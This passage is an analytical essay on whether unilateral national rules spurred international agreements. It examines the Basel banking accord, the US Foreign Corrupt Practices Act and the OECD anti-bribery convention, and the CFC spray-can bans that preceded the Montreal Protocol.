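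Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that there were no joint gains. They say that American politicians wanted to move income from Japanese banks to American ones, and obtained an agreement only after using the country's financial power to rule out the status quo. If they are right, American pressure made the no-agreement outcome worse for Japan, whereas A's restraint in the earlier example makes it better for B. Foreign banks that needed access to New York and London had reason to fear rules made without consulting their governments.

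If the 1988 Basle Accord was an attack on Japanese banks, the evidence suggests it failed. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, estimated that the accord made shareholders in Japanese banks 31.63 percent richer and had no significant effect on shareholders elsewhere. Japanese share prices were rising fast in those years, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Scott and Iwahara (1995), in *In Search of a Level Playing Field*, found that the accord did little to equalise competition between American and Japanese banks, because government support, tax and accounting rules still differed. According to Quillin, Japan also had a good deal of influence on the final draft.

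Oatley and Nabors may be right about motives, since a government can try to burden a rival and fail. But the evidence suggests that a country forced into negotiations may still get favourable terms. In both accounts, American power or leadership was essential.

The Basel accord would probably have come later without the American law, which gave American banks a reason to want foreign rules and required American officials to seek them. But the debt crisis had alarmed supervisors in many countries, and the Basel committee was already worried about falling capital levels in the early 1980s. The timing suggests that the deal with Britain was the more immediate cause, since the accord came four years after the American law but only eleven months after the British and American proposal. The case is therefore better evidence for acting first with a powerful partner than for acting first alone.

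### The cost of waiting for a common rule

The Basel accord also changed how some countries regulated banks. *From Basel to bailouts* (2015) argues that most European countries had successfully used a mix of other tools since the Second World War, including limits on lending and hands-on supervision. The accord instead concentrated on capital and credit risk. Established national systems had not prevented an agreement, but the accord was close to what the United States and Britain had already chosen.

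The new design proved hard to correct. It gave almost all business loans the same weight, so a bank needed as much capital to lend to a very safe corporation as to an indebted start-up that paid more interest. Banks also reduced the capital they needed by moving assets off their books. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used for this purpose equalled more than a quarter of total assets at the ten largest American banks.

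When the committee tried to revise the accord, governments defended the advantages the accord had given their own banks. Oatley reports that German authorities delayed the publication of proposals for this reason, while American and European officials disagreed over whether banks could use their own risk ratings. Oatley writes that better national rules were "being held hostage" until the international talks finished. The United States did not complete its rules for the second accord until 2007, almost two decades after the first accord.

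Oatley is sceptical of international financial regulation in general. The accord set only a minimum, so any government could have gone further alone. American regulators did so after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when they set a stricter limit on borrowing by their largest banks than the international one. Governments that waited were choosing to protect their banks from a competitive disadvantage. Oatley proposes that countries agree on broad principles, write their own detailed rules and review one another's. That would make mistakes easier to correct, but companies in a country that regulated first would find it harder to be sure that their rivals faced the same costs.

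Even after a successful agreement, a country may still debate whether to implement it. Kress and colleagues explain in *Basel Endgame* that the United States had pushed for common banking standards, and that the failure of three major American banks in 2023 drew attention back to a debate over whether it should implement them.

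## Did the American ban on foreign bribery lead to the 1997 treaty?

In 1977 the United States became the first country to ban its companies from bribing foreign officials. In 1997 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, signed a treaty that requires each of them to do the same. Without the American law, such a treaty probably would not have come when it did. But the law took two decades to produce one, and the law survived that long partly because American governments hardly enforced it.

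### A law passed for American reasons

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) grew out of the Watergate scandal. Investigators looking into illegal corporate donations to Richard Nixon's re-election campaign found that companies were also paying foreign politicians. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, offered an amnesty to companies that came forward, and more than 400 did. The most embarrassing case was Lockheed, a defence contractor that the government had recently rescued from bankruptcy. It had paid a Japanese prime minister and a Dutch prince.

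*Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017) finds that the senators behind the law worried more about the Cold War than about morality. Secret payments supported the Soviet claim that capitalism corrupts governments, and exposure of the payments brought down friendly politicians. The United States could therefore gain from restraining its own companies even if French and German companies kept paying bribes. A 1976 Senate report said that American legislation should not wait for a treaty, although several senators expected a law to strengthen the American position in negotiations.

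The Act forbids companies to give foreign officials anything of value to win or keep business. It also requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to keep accurate accounts, which makes bribes harder to hide. From the start it covered foreign companies with American listings, though prosecutors made little use of this until after the treaty. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed the bill, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016), while the chairman of Gulf Oil, which had had a bribery scandal, supported it. Several executives told Congress that a ban would help them refuse officials' demands for money.

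### An advantage for foreign companies

Many rival governments encouraged foreign bribery, which the United States had banned. Gutterman (2012) reports in *Easier Done Than Said* that about half the OECD's members, including France, Germany and Sweden, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. Embassy staff sometimes helped companies work out whom to pay.

Gutterman describes the competition for foreign contracts as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rivals do, each company does better by bribing, but efficient companies would all do better if nobody bribed. In a made-up example, an American company and a foreign one compete for contracts that each bring a profit of 10. A bribe costs 4, and only the winner pays it. If just one company offers a bribe, it wins. Otherwise each has an even chance.

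| | American company's average profit | Foreign company's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, so both bribe | 3 | 3 |
| Ban on the American company only | 0 | 6 |
| Treaty banning bribery by both | 5 | 5 |

Before the American ban, both companies would gain from a treaty, but after it, a treaty would reduce the foreign company's profit from 6 to 5. Hoel identified the same problem with pollution.

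The American company would do better under a treaty, which would give it 5, than under repeal, which would give it only 3 because it would have to compete in bribery again. A costly national rule usually gives companies more reason to seek its repeal than to extend it abroad. This difference may help explain why some American companies came to campaign for an international ban, although many others just wanted the law repealed.

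### Two decades without a treaty

In a 1981 survey by Congress's audit office, more than 30 percent of companies doing business abroad said the anti-bribery rules had caused American companies to lose sales. A White House task force had already estimated the cost at $1 billion a year. The companies had an interest in exaggerating, so the survey is better evidence of how much they disliked the law than of what it cost them.

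In 1988 Congress softened the Act but kept the ban. It clarified that a company had to know about a bribe to be guilty, though deliberately avoiding that knowledge was no defence. It also allowed payments that the host country's written law permits, and reasonable expenses such as officials' travel to see a factory. In the same 1988 law, Congress told the executive to pursue an agreement through the OECD.

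Earlier attempts to get a treaty had failed. Talks at the United Nations in the 1970s collapsed because of Cold War politics and a dispute over whether to count every payment to South Africa's apartheid government as illicit. The OECD adopted a general declaration in 1976 and then took no further action. In trade talks, other governments first denied that bribery was a trade issue. Later they asked for better access to the American market in return for anti-bribery rules, and the United States refused. Their reluctance is what we would expect from the example, since their companies were benefiting from the American ban and the United States was offering nothing in return for giving up that advantage.

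The OECD moved slowly after 1988. In 1994 it recommended that members take steps against foreign bribery, and in 1996 it recommended that they stop making bribes tax-deductible. In December 1997 all 29 members and five other countries signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which took effect in February 1999. It obliges each country to make foreign bribery a crime and to help the others investigate it.

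### How weak enforcement kept the law alive

The Justice Department and the SEC brought 40 cases under the FCPA between 1977 and 1996, and 428 between 1997 and 2016. Brewster calculates that the ten largest penalties averaged less than $10 million in the first period and $484 million in the second.

Brewster argues that the early leniency was strategic. By giving enforcers few resources, presidents limited the law's cost to American exporters, which weakened the campaign for repeal. But companies still faced a small risk of an embarrassing prosecution, so they had a reason to want their rivals bound too. General Electric, which had settled a bribery case, became a leading corporate campaigner for a treaty.

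There is better evidence for the neglect than for the strategy. Prosecutors also struggled to collect evidence abroad without help from foreign governments, and that alone would have kept the number of cases low. Whatever the reason, the United States restrained its companies much less than the text of the law suggests, and rivals gained less from that restraint. In the example, if the American company ignored the ban in more than a third of contracts, the foreign company's average profit would fall below 5, and a treaty would again benefit it.

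Weak enforcement may therefore have helped the negotiations as well as protecting the law from repeal. It would be a poor strategy for a rule against an urgent danger, since companies could ignore the rule until the talks ended.

Brewster calls the relationship between the law and the treaty "international resonance". The law created pressure in the United States for a treaty, and the treaty then allowed American officials to enforce the law. Before 1997, prosecuting only American companies would have helped their foreign rivals, while prosecuting foreign companies would have angered governments that saw nothing wrong with what the companies had done. Once those governments agreed that foreign bribery was a crime, they stopped obstructing American cases and began to supply evidence. Prosecutors could then pursue both American companies and their foreign rivals. By the end of 2016, foreign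 companies had paid seven of the ten largest penalties, including a record $800 million from Germany's Siemens.

The dates fit this theory only loosely. Brewster writes that the government opened more than 75 investigations in 1998, but the article cited for that number appeared in March 1997, nine months before countries signed the treaty. By another count, the government had brought only 52 cases by the end of 2000, so most of the growth came later. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a response to accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, gave prosecutors new powers. More foreign companies were also listing their shares in the United States, which made them subject to the FCPA. The treaty probably made the big foreign cases easier, but enforcement would have grown somewhat without it.

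### Why the treaty came in the 1990s

Brewster thinks the treaty would almost certainly not exist without the FCPA. But the law had been in force since 1977, so it alone can't explain why other governments changed their minds when they did.

Opinion about corruption had shifted. In the 1960s some prominent scholars thought bribes could help a country develop by getting business past a rigid bureaucracy. By the 1990s, economists had evidence that corruption held poor countries back, and in 1996 the president of the World Bank, James Wolfensohn, called it a cancer. Europe also had its own scandals, and France supported the OECD's work in 1994 partly because looking soft on corruption would have hurt its government at home. The end of the Cold War removed one of the disputes that had made the UN talks fail, and gave Western governments less reason to protect corrupt allies.

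In a 2002 article that Brewster draws on, the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal attribute the treaty to a combination of values and interests. Transparency International, a campaign group that former World Bank officials helped to found in 1993, opposed corruption because of the harm it does. American exporters and their government wanted to stop losing contracts. The campaigners made bribery hard to defend in Europe, and the United States kept the subject on the agenda long enough for the campaigners to have a negotiation to influence. The alliance resembles the one between environmentalists and shrimpers, except that much of the pressure here came from inside the countries that the United States wanted to bind.

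According to Gutterman, the American ban survived because legislators after Watergate could not publicly justify a vote for bribery, however many exports it might have saved. The chairman of Transparency International's American branch told him that members of Congress feared what an election opponent would make of such a vote. Brewster agrees that this mattered but doubts that moral feeling alone would have protected a law that cost companies a great deal. Both may be right, since Congress could have kept the ban because the public opposed bribery, while businesses did not fight it harder because enforcement was weak.

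Without the FCPA, the scandals and the new research would probably still have led to some agreement on corruption. Countries in the Americas adopted a convention in 1996, and the United Nations adopted one in 2003, though the United States took part in both negotiations. But the United States would have had much less reason to spend twenty years asking other countries to ban foreign bribery if its own companies had been free to bribe. The OECD convention also follows the American law in targeting the companies that pay bribes and in regulating their accounts. Without that law, a binding treaty like this would probably have come later, and governments might have concentrated on officials who take bribes.

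### Whether American prosecutions made other countries enforce their laws

Signing the treaty committed governments to prosecute their own exporters, and most were slow to start. By 2009, only 10 of the 33 original signatories other than the United States had completed a single case, according to Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*

American prosecutors may have pushed some countries to enforce their foreign bribery laws. Germany and Britain began to do so only after the United States had opened cases against Daimler and British Aerospace. In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) tested whether this pattern held among the treaty's original OECD signatories from 1998 to 2008. They estimated how a country's chance of bringing its first case changed after the United States prosecuted one of its companies. They suggested that an American case warns the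 country's other companies that they could be next, helps local prosecutors get resources, and gives opposition parties an issue to campaign on.

Kaczmarek and Newman found that a US prosecution multiplied the odds of a country's first case by about 20. Farrell (2012), in *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law*, took this to mean that many governments would not enforce their laws until the United States forced them to. The probability of a first case rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If a country had a 2 percent chance of bringing its first case in a given year, multiplying the odds by 20 would raise that chance to about 29 percent.

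Acorn and Allen repeated the study with official OECD data up to 2018, and the effect shrank to a factor of about 4.5. They also counted cases after a country's first, because a country that has really changed its policy should keep prosecuting. The effect of an American case on later enforcement was too small to distinguish from zero.

Acorn and Allen also suspected that exports had skewed the original result. Germany and Britain export a great deal to countries where officials expect bribes, so their companies were more likely to draw the attention of prosecutors in any country. Once Acorn and Allen took these exports into account, American prosecutions no longer had a statistically significant effect, even on first cases. Exports to corrupt countries did have a significant effect, and when they were about 2.7 times as large, the odds of enforcement were about 1.7 times as high.

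This is good reason to discard the factor of 20, but it doesn't show that American prosecutions had no effect. The sample has only 29 countries, and the range of uncertainty around Acorn and Allen's estimate for first cases runs from roughly halving the odds to more than quadrupling them. American pressure may well have mattered in Germany and Britain but not in most other places.

### The United States pauses its own law

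On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered a 180-day pause on new FCPA enforcement (Bitkower, Stanford and colleagues, 2025, *The Trump Administration Calls for a Pause on New FCPA Enforcement*). In the order, he objected to punishing Americans "for routine business practices in other nations" (quoted in Mondaq's *What the FCPA Criminal Enforcement Pause Means for Companies*). He told reporters that the law "sounds good on paper but practically it's a disaster" (International Bar Association, *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*).

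Exporters had made the same complaint in the 1970s. Earlier presidents responded by quietly neglecting the law, whereas Trump publicly defended the pause. This limits Gutterman's explanation, because the norm against bribery did not stop a president from openly suspending enforcement. The norm may still protect the statute, which Congress has not repealed.

The Justice Department ended the pause early, in June 2025, with guidelines that prioritize cases involving drug cartels, national security and American economic interests. By then it had dropped a case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025). It also ended deferred prosecution agreements early for several companies, including ABB and Honeywell, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA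 Winter Review 2026* (2026). Such agreements let a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA* found no SEC cases in 2025 and only about a dozen prosecutors left in the Justice Department's specialist unit.

Enforcement recovered only partly in 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the SEC had brought no new FCPA cases by mid-July and that the Justice Department was trying to drop some prominent older prosecutions. Also in mid-July, an American agricultural company agreed to pay a penalty of about $9.8 million for bribing Mexican border officials, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ And Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026). Even without adjusting for inflation, that is no more than a typical large penalty from the years before the treaty.

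Prosecutors have been more active against individuals. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) lists two guilty pleas in one month and a judge's refusal to overturn a former banker's conviction over bribes in Ghana. In November the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). That law, passed in 2023, targets foreign officials who demand bribes, so it does not add to the restrictions on American exporters.

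### How other countries responded

The convention says that national economic interest must not influence how a country investigates or prosecutes foreign bribery. The American order appealed to that interest, but the other parties had few ways to respond. They monitor one another through the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, whose 46 members include Brazil and South Africa. A country cannot veto the group's report on its own performance, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. If a country falls short, the group can publish criticism or send a delegation, but it cannot impose fines or trade sanctions.

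Transparency International (2025) wrote to the group nine days after the order to express concern. At the group's meeting in March, other countries also expressed concern and invited the United States to report back in June, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). The pause ended at about the time of the June meeting, as Ethixbase360's *Top Five Takeaways from the 2025 FCPA Year in Review Webinar* notes in its account of a talk by a former Justice Department official. Criticism from other members may have hastened the end of the pause, but the Justice Department had also finished its own review by then.

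Other governments have not responded to the pause by abandoning their laws. In March 2025, prosecutors in Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint anti-corruption task force. That month, Mauritius told the Working Group that it intended to apply to join the convention. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that Europe will uphold anti-corruption norms even without the United States. The Working Group has also continued to criticise its members. In July 2026 it told Slovakia to correct serious deficiencies in its foreign bribery law, according to the OECD's *The Slovak Republic needs to address serious deficiencies in its foreign bribery* (2026).

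### A treaty with one main enforcer

The convention was meant to make every exporting country police its own companies. In practice, the United States policed companies from many countries, so other governments could sign the treaty and do little. This worked as long as the United States was willing to do it, but it allowed one president's order to weaken the whole system. *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) argues that the pause and the staffing cuts have damaged both American enforcement and American leadership against corruption.

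Companies still have some reason not to pay bribes. American prosecutors usually have at least five years to bring charges, so the next administration could prosecute bribes paid during the pause. Foreign cooperation may be harder to restore. If other governments come to see American cases as a way to help American companies win contracts, they have less reason to hand over evidence, and according to Brewster, that evidence helped make the law enforceable.

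It is too early to tell whether others will take over. Foreign bribery cases take so long that most of those ending in 2026 began well before the pause. For example, Brazil's October settlement with a Swiss maker of banknote-printing equipment concerned payments made from 2008 to 2011.

The competing explanations make different predictions about the next few years. If other governments were leaving enforcement to the United States, they should enforce the ban more now that it has retreated. If they acted mainly because American prosecutors embarrassed them, as Kaczmarek and Newman's study suggests, they should enforce it less. Acorn and Allen's results imply that the American retreat will make little difference, and that countries whose companies sell most to corrupt governments will still bring most of the cases.

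## Did national bans on CFC spray cans lead to the ozone treaty?

In 1978 Sweden and the United States banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful environmental treaty ever signed, which makes it a natural example for people who think countries should act first. The bans helped bring it about mainly through their effect on American industry, which had lost business after the US ban and feared a second rule. They did little to persuade other governments, and they gave the two sides in the early talks something to argue about.

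CFCs do not burn or poison people, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and spray cans. They are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so people get more skin cancer and cataracts when there is less ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory of ozone loss in 1974.

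### From spray cans to Montreal

American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted, according to Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other companies followed. In March 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. The ban was cheap because other propellants already existed. Canada and Norway later adopted their own bans.

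The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted a different rule in March 1980. It told its members to stop companies from adding capacity to make the two most common CFCs, and to cut the use of these chemicals in spray cans by 30 percent from 1976 levels by the end of 1981. European factories could already make much more than they sold, so output could still grow. Sunstein notes that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers, heavily influenced the British government.

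The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began convening experts to draft a treaty in January 1982. The United States was not yet pressing for controls, because scientists had lowered their forecasts of ozone loss and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. Some American delegates even said that year that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they knew by then, which made the ban a poor example for other countries to follow.

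In 1983 the United States changed its position and asked other countries to ban CFC spray cans too. Sunstein points out that bans abroad would have benefited Americans at little or no extra cost, since the United States had already banned the cans. The Europeans refused, and in March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

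Talks on limits resumed in December 1986. On 16 September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They agreed to cut the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, in 1992.

### Each side proposes its own law

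At the last meeting before the Vienna conference, in January 1985, the United States, Canada and several Nordic countries wanted a treaty that started with spray cans. The Europeans wanted a worldwide cap on production capacity. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985) records each side's objections to the other's proposal. The American delegate said the cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. The Canadian delegate said a worldwide cap could transfer a lot of money from poorer countries to CFC producers in rich ones. The European delegate replied that the spray-can plan amounted to a short-term ban on aerosols, and that countries which had already banned them would not have to limit production at all.

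A made-up example shows why both criticisms were fair. Suppose the world uses 100 units of CFCs a year, half of them in spray cans, and every use grows by 3 percent a year. A capacity cap at 150 has no effect for about 14 years. A spray-can ban cuts use to 50 at once, but growth in other uses brings the total back to 100 after about 23 years and past 150 after about 37. A treaty might sensibly have combined the ban, for its immediate cut, with the cap, to limit later growth.

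CFC use had already begun to follow this pattern. UNEP's director told the meeting that since 1976 aerosol use of the two main CFCs had fallen by 51 percent, while other uses had risen by 36 percent. Combined production of the two chemicals by companies that reported to an industry association fell from about 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to less than 600,000 in 1982, then rose to 806,000 by 1987 (McDonald 1989, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*).

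The experts could not agree and sent both texts to Vienna. The two national rules may have contributed less to this disagreement than they seem to, even though they gave each side a ready-made proposal that would cost it almost nothing. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* attributes the difficulty of the early talks to poor understanding of the risks and doubts about the technology. European governments thought the science too weak to justify an expensive rule, and they would probably have resisted an aerosol ban even if the United States had never adopted one.

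### No credit for going first

The American ban also created a problem that lasted until the end of the negotiations. The protocol measured cuts from 1986 levels, so earlier cuts did not count. Suppose two countries each used 100 units of CFCs in 1975, half of them in spray cans. One banned the cans and used 50 units in 1986, while the other still used 100. The second country could then halve its use just by banning spray cans, but the first would have to cut 25 units from refrigerators, foam and other uses where CFCs were harder to replace.

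McDonald reports that spray cans accounted for 53 percent of the European Community's consumption of the two main CFCs in 1986. European companies could meet the early limits by giving up CFC spray cans, so they had more time than American companies to find substitutes for uses in which CFCs were harder to replace. The American delegation had anticipated this. In January 1985 it praised its own side's proposal partly because the proposal would reward governments for past action.

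Some American officials used the ban to argue for doing less. In May 1987 the Interior Department said that Europe and Japan should match the 1978 ban before anyone scheduled further cuts. A State Department memo, *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese* (Negroponte 1987), explains why other countries had rejected a similar proposal four years earlier. The Europeans saw the United States as a heavy polluter that had started to catch up, because even after the ban Americans used more CFCs per person than Europeans did, and American factories had made most of the long-lived CFCs that would go on damaging the ozone layer.

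### What the bans taught companies

By 1985 the United States could show that doing without CFC propellants was easy. Its delegate said that fears about flammable substitutes had proved unwarranted, and the Canadian delegate added that the alternatives were cheaper than CFCs. This is the kind of demonstration effect that Brandt's model describes, but it had little influence on European governments, perhaps because ICI and other producers cared more about losing their largest market than about the cost of a spray can.

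The ban also showed very little about replacing CFCs in other uses, since a gas that pushes deodorant out of a can may be useless in a refrigerator. The possibility of wider rules did more to encourage research into substitutes for those uses, while it lasted. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says it spent some $70 million, although in 1987 a company spokeswoman put the figure at only $15 million. DuPont stopped funding the research when the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s, and resumed it in 1986.

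Losing the spray-can market hurt American producers badly. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites an estimate that they lost 20 percent of the global market because of the American ban. These were mainly domestic sales that nobody else picked up, rather than leakage to foreign producers, because CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price and companies made them near their customers. But the American producers had seen their own government restrict them while their European rivals carried on, and they did not want that to happen again.

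### A lawsuit and a deadline

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and thereby endanger people. In October 1980, near the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, the agency said that CFC emissions were a growing threat to health, but it did nothing more. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in November 1984, arguing that its 1980 statement obliged it to act.

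The two sides settled, and in May 1986 a judge ordered the EPA to propose a decision by May 1987 and make it final by November. The court later extended the deadlines to December 1987 and August 1988. The order did not say what the decision should be, so in theory the agency could have chosen to do nothing. Colson (1987), a State Department lawyer, advised in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* that doing nothing would not survive a court challenge, given what the government had already said about the danger.

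American companies therefore faced a second unilateral rule, this time on refrigeration, foam and solvents as well. On 16 September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented producers and users and had opposed any controls, accepted a worldwide limit on the growth of production capacity. Ten days later DuPont went further and backed a protocol to limit emissions. It cited "significant trade and economic equity questions" and asked that any new American rules be consistent with international agreements.

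Congress added to the pressure. In early 1987, Senators John Chafee and Max Baucus introduced bills that would have cut American CFC production by 95 percent and restricted imports from countries that did not make similar cuts. In June, the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging the president to seek an international cut of at least 50 percent.

The State Department used these threats in arguments with the rest of the government. Its chief negotiator, Benedick, warned in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987) that if the talks failed, a court or Congress would impose unilateral controls, "the worst possible outcome for U.S. industry and consumers". But the department did not want the EPA to regulate before the talks ended. It warned in its negotiating instructions of November 1986 that acting ahead of an agreement could undercut the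 global effort.

The EPA issued its final rule on 1 August 1988, the court's deadline. The rule copied the protocol's limits and would take effect only if the protocol did. When the EPA proposed the rule, the Alliance's director praised it for staying close to the international accord and said the key was to get other countries to take part, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

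### Did DuPont support the treaty for profit?

European producers suspected that DuPont had a substitute ready and wanted a treaty to create a market for it. Maxwell and Briscoe make a more careful version of this argument. They say that the two most common CFCs had brought in little profit since the late 1970s, because American spray-can sales had collapsed and left factories with spare capacity. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skills to make them. A company that sold 40 percent of the old volume at five times the price would double its revenue.

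No customer would pay the higher prices of substitutes while CFCs were still on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Most customers would not resist the switch very hard, since coolant accounts for only a small part of a refrigerator's price. If Maxwell and Briscoe are right, the 1978 ban unintentionally helped bring about the treaty by making CFCs a business that the largest producer could afford to lose.

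DuPont had put up with poor margins for years while opposing new rules, so they do not explain why it changed its mind in 1986. By then there was a court deadline, and British scientists had discovered severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In June, two DuPont scientists began a study that found growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested.

DuPont also seemed in no hurry to sell substitutes. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. When countries signed the protocol, a DuPont spokeswoman said the required cuts were unnecessary and substitutes were still five to seven years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. DuPont did not announce that it would stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988, days after an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern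 hemisphere.

The profits were also less certain than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies, which bought DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them. Congress taxed CFCs in 1989, which took some of the gain from higher prices, and in 1990 it limited some of the substitutes. But these setbacks came after 1986, so they are weak evidence of what DuPont expected then.

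Falkner puts two of DuPont's rivals, ICI and the French company Atochem, among the producers best placed to develop substitutes, yet Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. If the hope of selling substitutes had been enough, both companies should have supported the treaty as early as DuPont did. They were not facing an American court order, but they also still had a large spray-can business to protect, so their behaviour also fits the profit explanation.

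Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont preferred a watered-down treaty to stricter rules at home, and that its support depended on American officials' assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. The most likely explanation is that DuPont expected some kind of restrictions and chose the kind that would also bind its competitors. The prospect of selling substitutes made that choice easier, but DuPont probably would not have made it in 1986 without the threat of regulation.

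### When acting alone pays for itself

Ozone protection was also unusually good value for the United States. Sunstein reproduces EPA estimates, in billions of 1985 dollars, of what the country would gain if it made the protocol's cuts alone and if everyone else made them too.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
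| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If the United States acted alone, it would gain about 65 times what it spent. Most of the benefit would come from preventing deaths from skin cancer, which the EPA projected as far ahead as 2165. Such distant forecasts are very uncertain, and Sunstein notes that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But the estimated ratio would have to be about 65 times too high before the costs of acting alone exceeded the benefits.

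This is why the usual free-riding problem did not apply. In Hoel's model, a country does less when others do more, because its own effort is then worth less to it. But even if other countries' cuts had reduced the value of American action by nine-tenths, the United States would still have gained more than six times what it spent, so a government that understood this would have had no reason to wait for other countries to act.

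Donald Hodel, President Reagan's interior secretary, led a group of officials who opposed large cuts in CFCs. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes how the White House's own economists, who were sceptical at first, helped to defeat Hodel's group. In May 1987 the economists estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, and that the benefits would be about 100 times the costs. In June Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA, although the alternative's unpopularity in Congress may also have influenced him.

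The table also shows why the United States still needed a treaty. Acting alone would only have delayed the damage, because growing emissions elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100 as if the United States had done nothing. An agreement added $2.2 trillion to American benefits at no extra cost. But because the United States gained so much from acting alone, it could not believably threaten to keep using CFCs if other countries refused to cut theirs, which weakened its bargaining position in one respect.

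Other countries saw a different balance of costs and benefits. Sunstein suggests that nations with mostly dark-skinned populations had relatively little to gain from cutting CFCs, because their people are less likely to get skin cancer from sunlight, and that many governments would make large cuts only if others did too. He concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by not cutting, whatever the others do. That seems right for the United States, but less clearly so for countries that expected smaller benefits.

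### The ozone hole and the timing of the treaty

In May 1985, two months after governments failed to agree on controls in Vienna, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. No model had predicted this, and the idea of an ozone "hole" alarmed the public far more than a slow decline would have. In 1986 a large scientific assessment concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause major losses elsewhere too. Researchers did not firmly establish that chlorine had caused the hole until just after the Montreal meeting.

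These discoveries explain the revival of the talks much better than the spray-can ban does, since the ban was already seven years old. But they do not explain why the United States and the European Community reacted so differently to the same evidence. The United States proposed cuts of up to 95 percent, the Community at first wanted only a freeze, and the 50 percent cut was a compromise. US domestic law probably accounts for part of the difference, because it gave American companies a reason to accept a treaty and gave officials a deadline.

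Without the 1978 bans, the ozone hole would probably still have led to a treaty, perhaps a few years later. The United States would have come to the talks with a larger and more profitable CFC industry, which might have resisted as hard as ICI did. However, the 1977 Clean Air Act amendment looks more important than the ban. Campaigners could have sued under the amendment even if there had been no ban, and their lawsuit made further national rules hard to avoid.

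The bans had less influence on the treaty's form. The treaty limited each country's total production and consumption, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, instead of adopting the American ban or the European capacity cap. Governments could make whichever cuts were cheapest, which ended the dispute over whose law to copy.

Once the treaty existed, other countries followed a unilateral move much faster. In early 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995, five years ahead of the international schedule. That November the treaty's members adopted almost the same date. They might have done this anyway, because they had all seen worrying new measurements from the Arctic, but they also already shared a limit and had a regular meeting where they could revise it.

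### Trade bans and money for poorer countries

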